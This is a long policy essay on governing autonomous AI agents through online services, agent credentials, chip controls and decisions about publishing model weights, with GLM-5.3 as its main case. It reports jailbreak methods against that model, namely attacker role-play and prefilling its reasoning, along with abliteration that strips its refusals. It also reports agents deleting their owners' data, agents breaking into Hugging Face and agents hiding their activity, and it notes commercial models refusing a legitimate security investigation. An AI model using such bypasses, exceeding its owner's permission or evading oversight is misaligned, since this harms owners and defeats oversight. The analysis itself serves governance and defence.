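Customers can still switch to another company's model, since OpenClaw also accepts subscriptions from OpenAI, Alibaba, MiniMax and Z.ai. After the April change, some users began looking at local models to avoid usage limits altogether. A company that restricted agents for safety reasons would lose customers in the same way, and they would probably be the ones it most wanted to restrain.

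### The accounts an agent uses

The services where an agent has accounts can see what it does there but very little else. An email provider sees how many messages the agent sends or deletes. GitHub sees the agent's code and comments, and a bank sees whom the agent pays and how much. WhatsApp encrypts messages, so Meta mostly learns who contacts whom and when. None of these companies normally sees the owner's instructions or knows which model the agent runs on.

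Online services can often limit what an agent does without knowing which model it runs. If an email provider allows only fifty deletions an hour, the limit applies whether the agent runs Claude, Gemma 4 or a model without any safeguards. The provider can also keep deleted messages for a month, which makes a mistake like the one that deleted Summer Yue's emails much less serious. GitHub could limit how many contributions a new account may submit to strangers' projects each day.

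A bank could have stopped the bookshop owner's €380 order where OpenClaw's own approval system would have failed. If the bank asks her to confirm online payments on her phone, the order waits until she wakes up, however permissive her harness is. This wouldn't help if the distributor bills her monthly, as suppliers often do, though the distributor could ask for the confirmation instead. It also wouldn't help if the confirmation code arrived by email, since the agent reads her mailbox.

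An attacker can get round these services fairly easily by opening new accounts under false names. For an ordinary owner, getting round them is harder than changing models. A bookseller, for example, can replace Claude with DeepSeek in a minute, but her customers are on WhatsApp and her books come from one distributor. The services she can't easily leave therefore have more influence over her agent than the companies that supply its model.

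### Registering agents

Most services can't tell an agent from its owner, so they have to treat both alike. If agents carried identification, a service could set separate rules for them and people harmed by an agent could trace its owner, which is roughly what Shambaugh wants. The identification could work much like the certificates browsers use to check whether a website is genuine.

The bookshop owner would first register her agent with an organisation that online services trust, such as a bank or a public office. The organisation would check her identity and issue a credential, a digital statement that the agent has a registered owner. Her harness would store the credential along with a secret key. When the agent visited the distributor's website, the harness would sign the request with the key to prove that it came from the credential's holder. The website would check the signature and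 confirm with the issuer that the credential was still valid. The website could then apply its own rules, such as accepting orders up to €400 without a person's confirmation, and record the agent's number.

The distributor wouldn't have to learn her name. If the agent misbehaved, the distributor would report the number, and the issuer could warn her, cancel the credential or identify her to a court. The issuer could shut the agent out of every participating service at once by cancelling the credential, even if the agent ran on downloaded weights.

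A credential shows who is responsible for an agent but doesn't show whether the agent behaves well. The owner can replace the model the day after registering. An agent hijacked through a hostile email still has a valid credential, and a malicious skill could steal the credential's key and use it elsewhere.

A bigger problem is that an agent can withhold its credential. OpenClaw can use a browser where its owner is already logged in, on her own computer and internet connection, so the website receives almost the same information as if she were clicking herself. A visitor without a credential could be a person or an unregistered agent. Activity patterns can reveal some agents, as when MJ Rathbun's account worked for 59 hours without a break, but an owner who wants to hide an agent can schedule pauses.

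To close this gap, services would have to make users prove that they are human. Everyone would lose some privacy, and the check still might not work, because a person could pass it and then hand the browser to an agent. Registration is more likely to succeed if services reward it, for example with higher limits or access to functions that they deny to anonymous programs. Businesses would then have a reason to register their agents, but people who plan to harass or defraud others would still not do so.

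### WhatsApp and the power of large services

A service that can exclude harmful agents can also exclude competing ones. Meta, which owns WhatsApp and has its own AI assistant, blocked rival assistants from the app. The competition policy researcher FitzGerald (2026), in *OpenClaw Shows AI Agents Don't Need to Be Vertically Integrated*, writes that the Italian Competition Authority and the European Commission quickly intervened with interim measures. These are temporary orders an authority can issue before deciding a case, when waiting might let the damage become permanent.

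He argues that Meta's ban was unusually visible, and that a platform can get the same result without attracting attention by never letting outside agents in. He wants regulators to make the largest platforms give others meaningful access, because otherwise projects like OpenClaw can't become a real alternative. He also warns that a platform's own agent could favour the platform's products. Google was fined €2.4 billion for placing rival shopping services below its own in search results. Users would find such favouritism harder to notice in an agent, because it often recommends only one option while a search page shows several.

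FitzGerald's proposal conflicts with using services to restrain agents. If the law obliges WhatsApp to admit every agent, WhatsApp loses its simplest way to control them. A reasonable compromise would let a service exclude agents for what they do, such as sending spam, or for lacking a credential, as long as it applies the same rule to its own assistant. Meta's ban would fail this test. But a company can nearly always find a technical reason to keep a rival out, and the dispute over Antigravity shows that outsiders can't easily judge whether that reason is the real one.

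There is a similar conflict over privacy. FitzGerald likes that OpenClaw users can rotate between models, because no provider then builds a complete record of their lives. Rotation can also hide a harmful agent from providers, as it may have done with MJ Rathbun. A rule that gave one company the full record would help it find dangerous agents, but would also show it in detail what everyone else does with theirs.

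A company has the most power over agents when it supplies both the model and the user's accounts. After the Antigravity restrictions, some OpenClaw users claimed that they had lost their entire Google accounts. OECD's *Google Restricts and Suspends AI Ultra and Antigravity Users* (2026), an entry in its AI incident register with an AI-generated summary, repeats the claim. Google said it had cut off only Antigravity. If the users were right, they also lost their email because of a dispute over the cost of running a model. Any plan that relies on large services to control agents should therefore include a way to appeal, and probably a rule that a company may not close a mailbox because of a dispute over a model.

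### The owner's own files

Online services can control only what happens in the accounts they provide, and much of an agent's work happens on its owner's machine. When the bookshop owner's agent overwrote her stock sheet, Telegram, her bank and the distributor could not have known, and only a company hosting the model could have noticed.

The same is true if the agent deletes her photographs or goes through her private letters. A service can intervene only if the agent later sends something through an account on that service. An agent that writes attack code on its owner's machine may not use any such account until the code is finished, and the first outsiders with a chance to stop it could be the people who run the network it attacks.

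## Can limits be set through chips and computing power?

An agent that uses no outside account still needs hardware to run its model. Governments already restrict exports of the most advanced AI chips, and some researchers and legislators want to use chips to control more of what people do with AI. How far this could restrain agents depends first on how much hardware their models need.

### How much hardware a model needs

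A chip runs a model quickly only if the weights fit in its memory. Developers often publish each weight as a 16-bit number, and users can round the weights to 8 or 4 bits with some loss of quality. The memory needed, in gigabytes, is the number of weights in billions times the bits per weight, divided by eight. *Alert* (Sivesind, 2026) gives the size of GLM-5.2 as 744 billion weights, which fill 372 GB at 4 bits each. The table compares GLM-5.2 with a model of 30 billion weights, using the memory sizes listed for Nvidia's chips in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026).

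| Model | Bits per weight | Memory for the weights | Minimum hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 16 | 1,488 GB | 19 data-centre chips of 80 GB |
| GLM-5.2 | 8 | 744 GB | 10 data-centre chips of 80 GB |
| GLM-5.2 | 4 | 372 GB | 5 data-centre chips of 80 GB |
| 30-billion model | 16 | 60 GB | 2 gaming cards of 32 GB |
| 30-billion model | 8 | 30 GB | 1 gaming card of 32 GB, nearly full |
| 30-billion model | 4 | 15 GB | 1 gaming card of 32 GB, half empty |

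The model also needs working memory for the text it is processing, and agents in long sessions process a lot of text. The eight H200 chips in Saxe's example have 1,128 GB in total, which is more than enough for GLM-5.2 at 8 bits. Even at 4 bits, the model would fill twelve of the best gaming cards, although Sivesind writes that anyone can run it on "consumer-grade hardware". A computer with several hundred gigabytes of ordinary memory can also hold the model but normally runs it much more slowly, which may be acceptable to someone whose agent works overnight.

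Hardware controls could therefore reach many agents that run GLM-5.2, because their owners mostly have to rent data-centre chips or buy a whole server. Such controls could hardly reach an agent that runs a small model on a gaming computer. American export controls target specialised chips like the H100 rather than ordinary gaming cards, according to the Greek site Liberal.gr. Rahman and Tajdari note that proposals for monitoring AI computing also generally leave out consumer hardware.

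### Identity checks on rented chips

A cloud company that rents out chips knows less about an agent than an inference host does. The customer installs the model and the harness on the rented machine, so the company normally sees who pays, how many chips they use and for how long, but not the prompts.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) discusses a proposal by Egan and Heim to make cloud companies verify their customers, as banks must. Before renting out chips, a company would confirm the customer's identity, check the name against a list of barred parties and keep a record. It might also report unusually large orders. If investigators traced an agent's attack to a rented machine, they could then find out who had paid for the machine, at least if the cloud company was in a country that cooperates.

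The proposal is better suited to training large models than to running agents. Ansari points out that training customers tend to be large, easy to identify and committed to long jobs, while requests to a finished model are small, numerous and often sent by programs. An order for five chips for one night is unremarkable. A government could require checks on every customer, however small, but it would then collect the identities of many students and small businesses to find a few dangerous agents.

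Customers can also divide their work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends assuming that a cloud company's many customers may all be working for one actor. Agents are much easier to split up than a training run, whose parts must keep exchanging results, because each agent can work alone on a different company's chips.

The US government is trying to extend its controls to rented chips to curb China's access to them. According to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, the proposed Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department regulate the renting of chips in foreign data centres, which some Chinese companies use to get around export controls. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the White House has added similar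 provisions to another bill, the AI Overwatch Act. These measures depend on who the customer is and which country it comes from, regardless of whether anyone is supervising the customer's agents.

### Checking where chips are

The proposal closest to becoming law is location verification, which would help the authorities detect AI chips smuggled to China. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make chipmakers track advanced chips after export. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three methods the draft allows: inspections, statements by the companies, and signals from the chips.

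Liberal.gr explains how the signals could work. Servers in known places around the world would contact a chip and measure how long it takes to reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. Since the signal has to go there and back, a chip that replies within ten milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. If it replies that fast to a server in Singapore, it cannot be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away. Satellite positioning would be less reliable, because owners can fake the signals and data-centre walls often block them.

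Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, objects that owners could easily reroute or disable location signals. Timing a chip's replies mostly solves the rerouting problem, since a detour only makes the chip seem further away, provided that no other device can reply on its behalf. An owner could still disconnect the chip, but a chip that stops replying would at least attract attention. Hoefer's other objection, that a chip's location doesn't show who is using it, is harder to answer. A chip in Singapore may be serving an American company's local customers or an intermediary with links to China.

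The chip industry's objections have weakened. In March 2026 its American trade association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman co-sponsoring the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not confirm his account, according to *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). At the end of the month, Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies to use Fleet Intelligence, its chip-monitoring software, which can also track the chips' location.

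Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that a House committee approved the Chip Security Act. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that by early December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. That made it likely to become law, but Congress still had to pass the defence bill.

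Even if it passes, the act will do very little about autonomy. It covers exported chips, so an American who owns eight H200s would be unaffected. Owners of chips in permitted countries could still run any agent they like. According to Infobae, the act would let the authorities find a diverted chip but not switch it off.

### Limits built into the chip

Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced processor. Each chip would have to verify its licence before coming online. Unlike location verification, this could stop an agent on a private server, if the issuer withdrew the licence after a complaint. The licence resembles the agent credential that a website might demand, except that the owner couldn't get around it by using an ordinary browser. However, withdrawing it would also stop everything else the chip was doing. Gaming cards would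 presumably stay exempt.

Other proposals would use data from the chip to monitor its work. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes meters that count a chip's clock cycles to show how much computing it has done. Software could use such measurements to classify the work. Rahman and Tajdari built a classifier of this kind from readings that Nvidia's chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use. It distinguished model training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, but was less reliable when the user disguised the work.

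These measurements also have to be trustworthy. A cloud company can take readings from its own machines, but someone who owns the chip controls all the software on it and could falsify the readings. Rahman and Tajdari's method therefore needs protection built into the hardware to work on an unwilling owner.

A draft export framework from March 2026 contains a simpler limit. Gamereactor's *U.S legislation to force foreign investment when purchasing AI chips* reports that buyers of fewer than 1,000 chips might not need a licence if the manufacturer monitored the chips and blocked buyers from linking them. If the block applied even within a single server, it would limit how large a model buyers could run. GLM-5.2, for example, needs at least five 80 GB chips working together. But a single H200, with 141 GB of memory, could still hold a model of about 280 billion weights at 4 bits, or a smaller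 one if the agent needs much working memory.

### Can a chip's activity reveal an unattended agent?

A cloud company or chip can measure how much computing an agent uses, but can't detect whether a person is supervising it. Rahman and Tajdari sort workloads into training, running finished models, and computing unrelated to AI. A chatbot and an unattended agent both count as running finished models.

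This would be hard to fix with better sensors. When the scheduler started the bookshop owner's agent at three in the morning, the model did the same kind of calculation as it would have if she had typed a question. The difference was in the harness, which needs no AI chip and can run on a different computer from the model. Regular overnight activity is a clue, but a program that translates documents or sorts mail would produce a similar pattern.

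Ansari reviewed twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict the running of models and found that some commercial technology already supports fifteen of them, including permission rules for agents and switches that stop a running agent. However, Ansari based these ratings on the services of large commercial providers and treats models on people's own hardware as a gap in coverage. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likewise notes that most hardware-based controls are designed for training.

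Confidential computing might do better with customers who cooperate. The hardware runs a program in a sealed area and produces a signed statement identifying it, so outsiders can check which program is running without seeing the customer's data. A company could perhaps use this to prove that its agents run in a harness with approvals switched on. The statement still wouldn't show that anyone reads the approval requests, since a short script can approve them all.

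Privacy makes closer monitoring difficult. Power and temperature readings don't expose a user's letters, but they can't show whether the user approved a payment. To find that out, a cloud company would have to inspect the agent's messages and commands. Ansari warns that monitoring each request affects users' privacy far more directly than monitoring training runs. Such monitoring would be especially intrusive for an agent with standing access to a user's mailbox and bank account.

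A government could instead cap the amount of computing each customer uses, but how much computing an AI uses has little to do with whether anyone supervises it. An agent that checks a mailbox once an hour uses much less than a person who spends the afternoon making videos with AI. The cap would also become less effective every year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Some of that fall comes from competition rather than efficiency, so the computing required probably falls more slowly than the price.

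### Chips already sold and smaller models

Any mechanism that has to be built into chips will be missing from the chips people already own. Those chips will make up a shrinking share of total computing power, because sales are growing so quickly. *Data Insights*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If that continued for two years, all the chips sold until now would provide roughly a sixth of the total. Those chips could still run an enormous number of agents, and their owners would have good reason to keep them in use.

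Border enforcement is also imperfect. Epoch AI found trade data consistent with more than $3 billion worth of chips being smuggled into China through Malaysia.

Better small models are a more serious problem for hardware controls. Epoch AI's latest estimate for consumer hardware, dated August 2025 on its *Open-weight models* page, is that a single top gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, could run models as good as the best from six to twelve months earlier. The card cost less than $2,500. Epoch AI cautions that small open models are more likely to be optimised for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

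That caution seems especially relevant to agents, which must recover from mistakes and keep track of long tasks. Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, predicted that in about 18 months one RTX 5090 would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2. Since GLM-5.2 was somewhat behind the best closed models, his forecast implies that what runs on such a card would lag them by well over a year. This is only one speaker's prediction, but he was arguing for running AI at home, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the wait.

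Even with a lag of two years, hardware controls would limit any particular capability only temporarily. They could delay when an ordinary person can run a dangerous model at home, which would give defenders time to repair software or improve bank checks. Preventing this entirely would require controls on gaming cards, which would affect millions of people who have nothing to do with AI agents.

### Large models and large fleets

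Supporters of hardware controls can reply that the largest models matter most and still need data-centre hardware. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) argues that running and fine-tuning these models takes so much computing power and skill that the risk of misuse is concentrated among well-resourced actors. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, produced the framework with Z.ai, which has an interest in presenting models like GLM-5.2 as manageable. The memory estimate supports the argument for people who want to run the model at home, but the argument is weaker for people who can rent eight chips for a few hours.

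The well-resourced actors may also be the hardest to control. Ansari found no mechanism adequate against a state running its own models. A state can buy chips through intermediaries, own its data centres and refuse inspections. The export order that made Anthropic disable two hosted models in June 2026 worked because an American company could carry it out, but a foreign government running models on its own servers doesn't depend on such a company.

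The case for hardware controls is stronger when someone wants to run a very large number of agents. Suppose one server with eight chips can keep fifty agents busy, though the real number depends heavily on the model and the work. A fleet of 10,000 agents would then need 200 servers, or 1,600 chips. An order of that size is hard to hide from a cloud company that checks its customers, and restricting it would limit how much the fleet could do.

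Chips are also scarce enough to make fleets expensive. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found in June that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Supply is catching up in some respects. Epoch AI estimated in November that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6 times in a year. A threshold based on the number of chips would therefore have to be lowered regularly to keep catching fleets of the same size.

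But a small number of agents can already do serious damage. According to Dream, the attackers in Taiwan used no more than eight agents at a time. On the same assumption, a single server could have run all of them.

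## Is the decision to publish weights the lever that matters most?

Deployers, online services, inference hosts and cloud companies can restrain some agents, but they can do little about a hostile owner who runs downloaded weights on a private server. Many researchers therefore think the most important decision is the developer's choice of whether to publish the weights.

### The argument from irreversibility

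The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can take them back.
2. Publication ends the developer's ability to monitor, update or withdraw the copies that people download.
3. The controls that other people can apply later are only partial.
4. The strongest check on a dangerous model must therefore come before publication.

Hardly anyone disputes the factual claims about recall and monitoring. AISI describes the loss of both abilities as permanent. Tse and colleagues add that a developer can always publish a private model later but can't make a published one private. Waiting a few months means losing whatever good the model would have done in that time, but a developer that publishes a dangerous model can't correct the mistake.

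The consequences of a bad release fade as better models and defences appear, because its marginal risk, meaning what it adds to the models and tools people already have, shrinks. But developers who judge their releases by marginal risk can also encourage each other to release models. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, recounts OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b on practical biology knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. The model came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's best closed model, and open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. Each company can point to the others and conclude that its own release adds little, and that release then becomes part of the baseline for the next one. Tse and colleagues warn that such small increases can add up to a large one.

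The premise that later controls are only partial is much stronger for deliberate misuse than for accidents. A bank that asks for confirmation on the owner's phone can stop a careless bookseller's agent from overspending, whichever model it uses, but the people who broke into Taiwanese government systems faced no such check.

The conclusion also depends on an unlisted assumption, that a check before publication can recognise a dangerous model. Zhang cites the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can reveal danger but can't establish safety. That month, Anthropic admitted that it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately resourced state programme develop weapons of mass destruction. A developer that waits for proof of safety may never publish a frontier model, while one that publishes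 unless its tests find a danger will sometimes release a dangerous model. Much of the dispute over open weights is about which of these errors is worse.

### How Z.ai released GLM-5.3

Developers also have options between publishing weights and withholding them. On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but gave access only to selected security partners, in controlled environments. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, the company said it would delay the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. An observer quoted by Baptista and Chen knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying weights. Z.ai then widened access and opened its API. It published the weights on 25 August, three days before its own deadline, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*.

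Z.ai had said it would use the delay to finish its security assessments and strengthen the model's safeguards, but it is hard to tell what the company changed. Its model card on Hugging Face, *GLM-5.3*, includes capability scores and instructions for running the model, but not safety test results or an account of how the published weights differ from the version the partners received.

The delay gave defenders some time, since the partners could work with the model for eleven days before attackers could download it. Z.ai claims that its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, though that total isn't limited to those eleven days. After a flaw is found, someone still has to write a fix and users have to install it. Anthropic gave defenders a much longer lead with Claude Mythos Preview, a model with similar skills that it never released to the general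 public. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic's partners used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai had planned to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. Z.ai can still enforce such a rule on its own servers, but not on downloaded copies. By the time Axios covered the announcement, the company had conceded that it wouldn't be able to control how people modified or used the model.

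The model card also shows that a single check may reveal little about what a model can become with more training. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had published in June, and all its improvements come from further post-training. On ExploitGym, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, that training raised the number of tasks solved within six hours from 39 to 130 out of 869. GLM-5.2's scores in June therefore understated what its weights could become by August. Most outsiders could not have produced the same improvement because they lack Z.ai's training data or computing power, but a government or a rival company might have.

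### What Anthropic found in the published model

Anthropic published its own tests of GLM-5.3 on 29 September. Fasano and colleagues concluded that the model could build complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview could, and that GLM-5.3's lax safeguards significantly increased what malicious hackers could do. They added that defenders could benefit from the same skills.

*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports results on ExploitBench, a set of flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. GLM-5.3 produced a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Chance could easily explain a gap that small. Anthropic also ran 100 tasks from an internal test in which the model has to take full control of a program. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% of them, Mythos in 6%, and the open-weight models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1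 Flash in none, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*.

A result from the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash bears more directly on autonomy. The testers gave it public information about two flaws, including a recent one in Chrome, and it combined them into a working attack. This took the model eight hours, required 20 minutes of a person's attention, and would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

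Tom's Hardware reports that GLM-5.3, as published, refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's models. But its refusals were easy to get around. A prompt that cast the model as an autonomous attacker worked in 64% of tests. Writing the opening of the model's private reasoning, so that it continued as if it had already agreed, worked in 92%. Anthropic also removed refusals from the weights with a technique called abliteration, which suppresses the internal activity associated with refusing. The altered GLM-5.3 refused only 6% of harmful requests, and the altered Flash version refused 14%. Kumari notes that the altered model still performed most of its normal tasks. If Z.ai did strengthen the refusals during the delay, that work won't stop anyone willing to edit the weights.

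Anthropic has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells closed models in competition with Z.ai, is considering a stock market listing, and would gain if customers or legislators came to distrust open weights. It also chose the tests, one of which only Anthropic can run. But CAISI, a government agency that doesn't sell models, had found on 17 September that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model for cyber work. The results on refusals also fit what other researchers have found in other open-weight models. Anthropic's account of what the model can do therefore seems fairly reliable, but its judgement of how much more dangerous the world has become deserves more caution.

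OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had given a similar warning on 17 August, and his company also sells closed models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, which reports his warning, suggests that the alarm may exceed the threat and cites a joint American and British evaluation of Kimi K3 in July. That evaluation is weak reassurance about GLM-5.3, since Kimi K3 failed every task in Anthropic's internal test. The hardware needed to run the full GLM-5.3 is a better reason for calm, but only until smaller models catch up.

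### Three proposals for deciding before release

Toh and Jain propose that regulators decide who may use which models, under a system of three tiers. The learning tier would be open. The exploration tier would give researchers and businesses stronger models, with registration and monitoring that tighten as capability rises. Only vetted organisations could use the models in the frontier tier, and nobody could download them.

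A regulator would rate each system on its capability, its autonomy, the stakes in the field where people use it, and its purpose and safety record. Each rating would correspond to a tier from 1 to 3, and the system would go into the highest of the four. A mediocre model that controls a power station would therefore belong in the top tier, even if the same model would be harmless as a homework assistant.

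In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose that a model's openness depend on demonstrated safety. They want government safety institutes to work with experts in fields such as biology and chemistry to set the thresholds and tests. Verified researchers could download some models that fail the test for general release, much as approved scientists can use the medical records in UK Biobank. Other researchers could experiment with a model in a sandbox without holding its weights. A model that can't be released safely would not be released at all. Özcan and colleagues object that one company can now publish a model with minimal testing even though another company would consider it too dangerous to release.

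Tse and colleagues, whose framework Z.ai helped write, leave the decision with the developer but want a lower threshold for open weights. A capability that is acceptable behind an API, where the company can watch for abuse, may be unacceptable in a model that anyone can download. Developers should therefore test what a well-resourced attacker could get out of the model by fine-tuning it, rather than how the model behaves as released.

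The framework sorts releases into green, yellow and red zones. In the green zone, the developer can publish the weights because even altered versions would pose an acceptable risk. In the yellow zone, it should restrict access or release in stages, and in the red zone it should suspend the release. The zones depend partly on how well society can withstand the harm, so the same model might be acceptable in one country and not in another. This makes them hard to apply to downloadable weights, which become available in every country at once.

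| Proposal | Who decides | When the weights stay private | What it does about autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toh and Jain | Regulators or an independent evaluation body | Whenever any rating puts the system in the top tier | Rates it on a five-level scale |
| Özcan and colleagues | Developers, using outside standards | Until there is credible evidence that the risks are manageable | No separate measure |
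| Tse and colleagues | The developer | While altered versions would pose an unacceptable risk | Asks for new tests when agent capabilities change |

Tse and colleagues present the GLM-5.3 release as an example of staged access, but it is an awkward one because staged access reduces risk only while it lasts. Their framework treats safety training as the only protection that still applies after publication. Under the framework, Z.ai could publish the full weights only if it concluded that even a version without refusals posed an acceptable risk. The model card contains no test of such a version, and the one Anthropic made was a capable hacking tool. The framework appeared after the release, so Z.ai may not have applied it to GLM-5.3, but the company's next release will show whether it follows its own rule.

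The standard in *Beyond the Binary* is harder to meet. If tests can't establish safety, the standard, read strictly, would block the release of every frontier model, and Özcan and colleagues accept that some models may never be safe enough to share. Toh and Jain are stricter still and would keep even a well-tested model private once it reached the frontier. They concede that weights leak and that some developers will publish anyway, so their scheme would make frontier releases rarer but wouldn't end them.

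### Would any of them test an agent left on its own?

None of the three proposals includes a test of a model running unattended with standing access to someone's accounts. Toh and Jain come closest, with an autonomy scale that starts at 0 for a system that only answers prompts. A system at level 3 works for long periods with delegated authority, and one at level 4 can acquire resources, start further agents or change its own deployment. Either of these top two levels pushes a system towards the frontier tier, even if it isn't especially capable.

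A weights file is hard to rate for autonomy because it has none until somebody puts it in a harness. In OpenClaw, Gemma 4 can work all night for its owner and change which model the agent runs on, so it would probably score 3 or 4. If regulators rated models by what a free harness lets them do, they would have to restrict nearly every model that can use tools, including many that Toh and Jain would like students to have. If they rated the file as the developer ships it, it would score 0 and the rating would never restrict anything. Regulators could avoid the problem by measuring how well a model behaves when nobody is watching, but the proposal doesn't explain how to measure that.

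Tse and colleagues leave loss of control (AI systems acting outside human control) out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that open weights make it worse. The best-known incident of 2026 supports their view, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, which had kept the weights private and was running the agents inside its own evaluation.

The missing evidence is less reassuring than it sounds, though, because the same framework warns that developers can't see what happens to downloaded copies, so loss of control on private machines could easily go unrecorded. Nor can anyone shut down every copy of a published model the way a company can shut down its own agents. Open weights might therefore make control much harder to regain, even if they don't change the chance of losing it. The framework isn't entirely consistent on this point, because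 it adopts a set of red lines that does include loss of control.

Existing benchmarks don't fill the gap. Some of the runs behind GLM-5.3's published scores lasted up to ten hours, with nobody approving each step. But the runs took place in isolated containers, and the scores measure whether the model finished the task. A model that stopped to ask a question would not score higher for asking and might well fail the task.

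A more useful test would be fairly simple. Testers could install the model in OpenClaw with default settings, give it a mailbox, some files and a payment account with play money, and let it run unsupervised for a week. They could send it ambiguous requests and a few hostile emails, then record how often it asked before spending or deleting, and what it did when nobody answered. The result would depend on the harness as well as the model, so it couldn't settle whether to publish the weights. But it could show a developer that the model behaves badly in a program many people will use to run it.

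### What EU law requires of developers

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to draw up technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Developers are exempt from the first two duties, but not the other two, if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, its architecture and information on its use.

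The licence has to be genuinely free. This may matter for GLM-5.3, whose licence noze describes as nearly identical to the permissive MIT licence, except for one clause that applies above $10 billion.

The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single calculations). Article 55 requires developers of these models, whether open or closed, to test them, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack.

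Some safety measures make little sense after a developer publishes a model's weights. Guarding weights against theft is pointless when anyone can download them, and a developer can report only the incidents it hears about. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice takes account of this. According to Özcan and colleagues, it steers developers of open-weight models towards safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to companies that use the model.

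Tse and colleagues explain that, under the Code, someone who modifies a model can become its provider, with a provider's duties, if the change significantly alters the model's capabilities or systemic risk. It isn't obvious that removing refusals counts. Doing so can take minutes and adds no new capability, but it may be the change that matters most to a potential victim.

Neither article forbids publication or requires a test of unattended operation. Article 55 could still delay a release, because a developer that can't reduce a serious risk after publishing has to do so beforehand. In practice, the Act mostly leaves the decision to developers but makes them justify a release.

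### The case for publishing

The strongest reply is that the powers a developer loses by publishing weights are also powers over its users. A company that can monitor, restrict and withdraw every copy of a model can do the same to the businesses and public services that depend on it. For example, OpenClaw users' agents stopped when Anthropic changed a setting on its servers. AISI says one benefit of open weights is that they give people a dependable base that no provider can change or retire.

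This concern grows as people hand more of their work to agents. If a few companies ran all the capable agents, they would influence what agents cost, which tasks they accept and which services they use, in every country where people use them. Toh and Jain admit that restricting frontier models concentrates capability in fewer hands. To offset this, they propose broad access to the middle tier, but regulators could narrow that tier whenever they became worried.

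Privacy is an especially good argument for open weights in agents. A chatbot's provider sees what the user chooses to type, but an agent with standing access to a mailbox may send its provider emails from the user's doctor, lawyer and children, none of whom agreed to this. If the model runs on the user's own machine, the emails can stay there. Supervised access for approved researchers doesn't address this privacy problem.

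Safety research also depends on open weights. Outsiders need the weights to examine a model's internals or to test whether its safeguards survive fine-tuning. Anthropic could abliterate GLM-5.3 only because Z.ai had published its weights, and Z.ai can't do the same to Claude. The public therefore knows more about how GLM-5.3's safeguards fail than about how Claude's would fail if its weights leaked. Staged access could preserve some of this research, but the developer would choose the researchers and has little reason to choose its harshest critics.

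Defenders benefit too. When commercial models refused to help Hugging Face investigate the attack, GLM-5.2 helped. But Zhang points out that an attacker needs only one flaw while a defender has to protect everything, and cites an early poll of experts that suggests attackers may benefit more, at least in the short term.

The July 2026 industry letter argues that openness makes safeguards easier to develop. Dario Amodei thinks the opposite is "at least as likely", which is a narrower claim than saying that open weights are too dangerous to allow. There is evidence for both views. Researchers used open models to find that filtering training data provides a longer-lasting safeguard than teaching refusals, but open weights also let an attacker try to break a safeguard thousands of times without anyone noticing.

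In 2024 the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended that the government prepare to monitor them and to act if their capabilities grew. GLM-5.3 appeared in 2026, and in August Axios reported that the Trump administration seemed to be considering ways to regulate such models.

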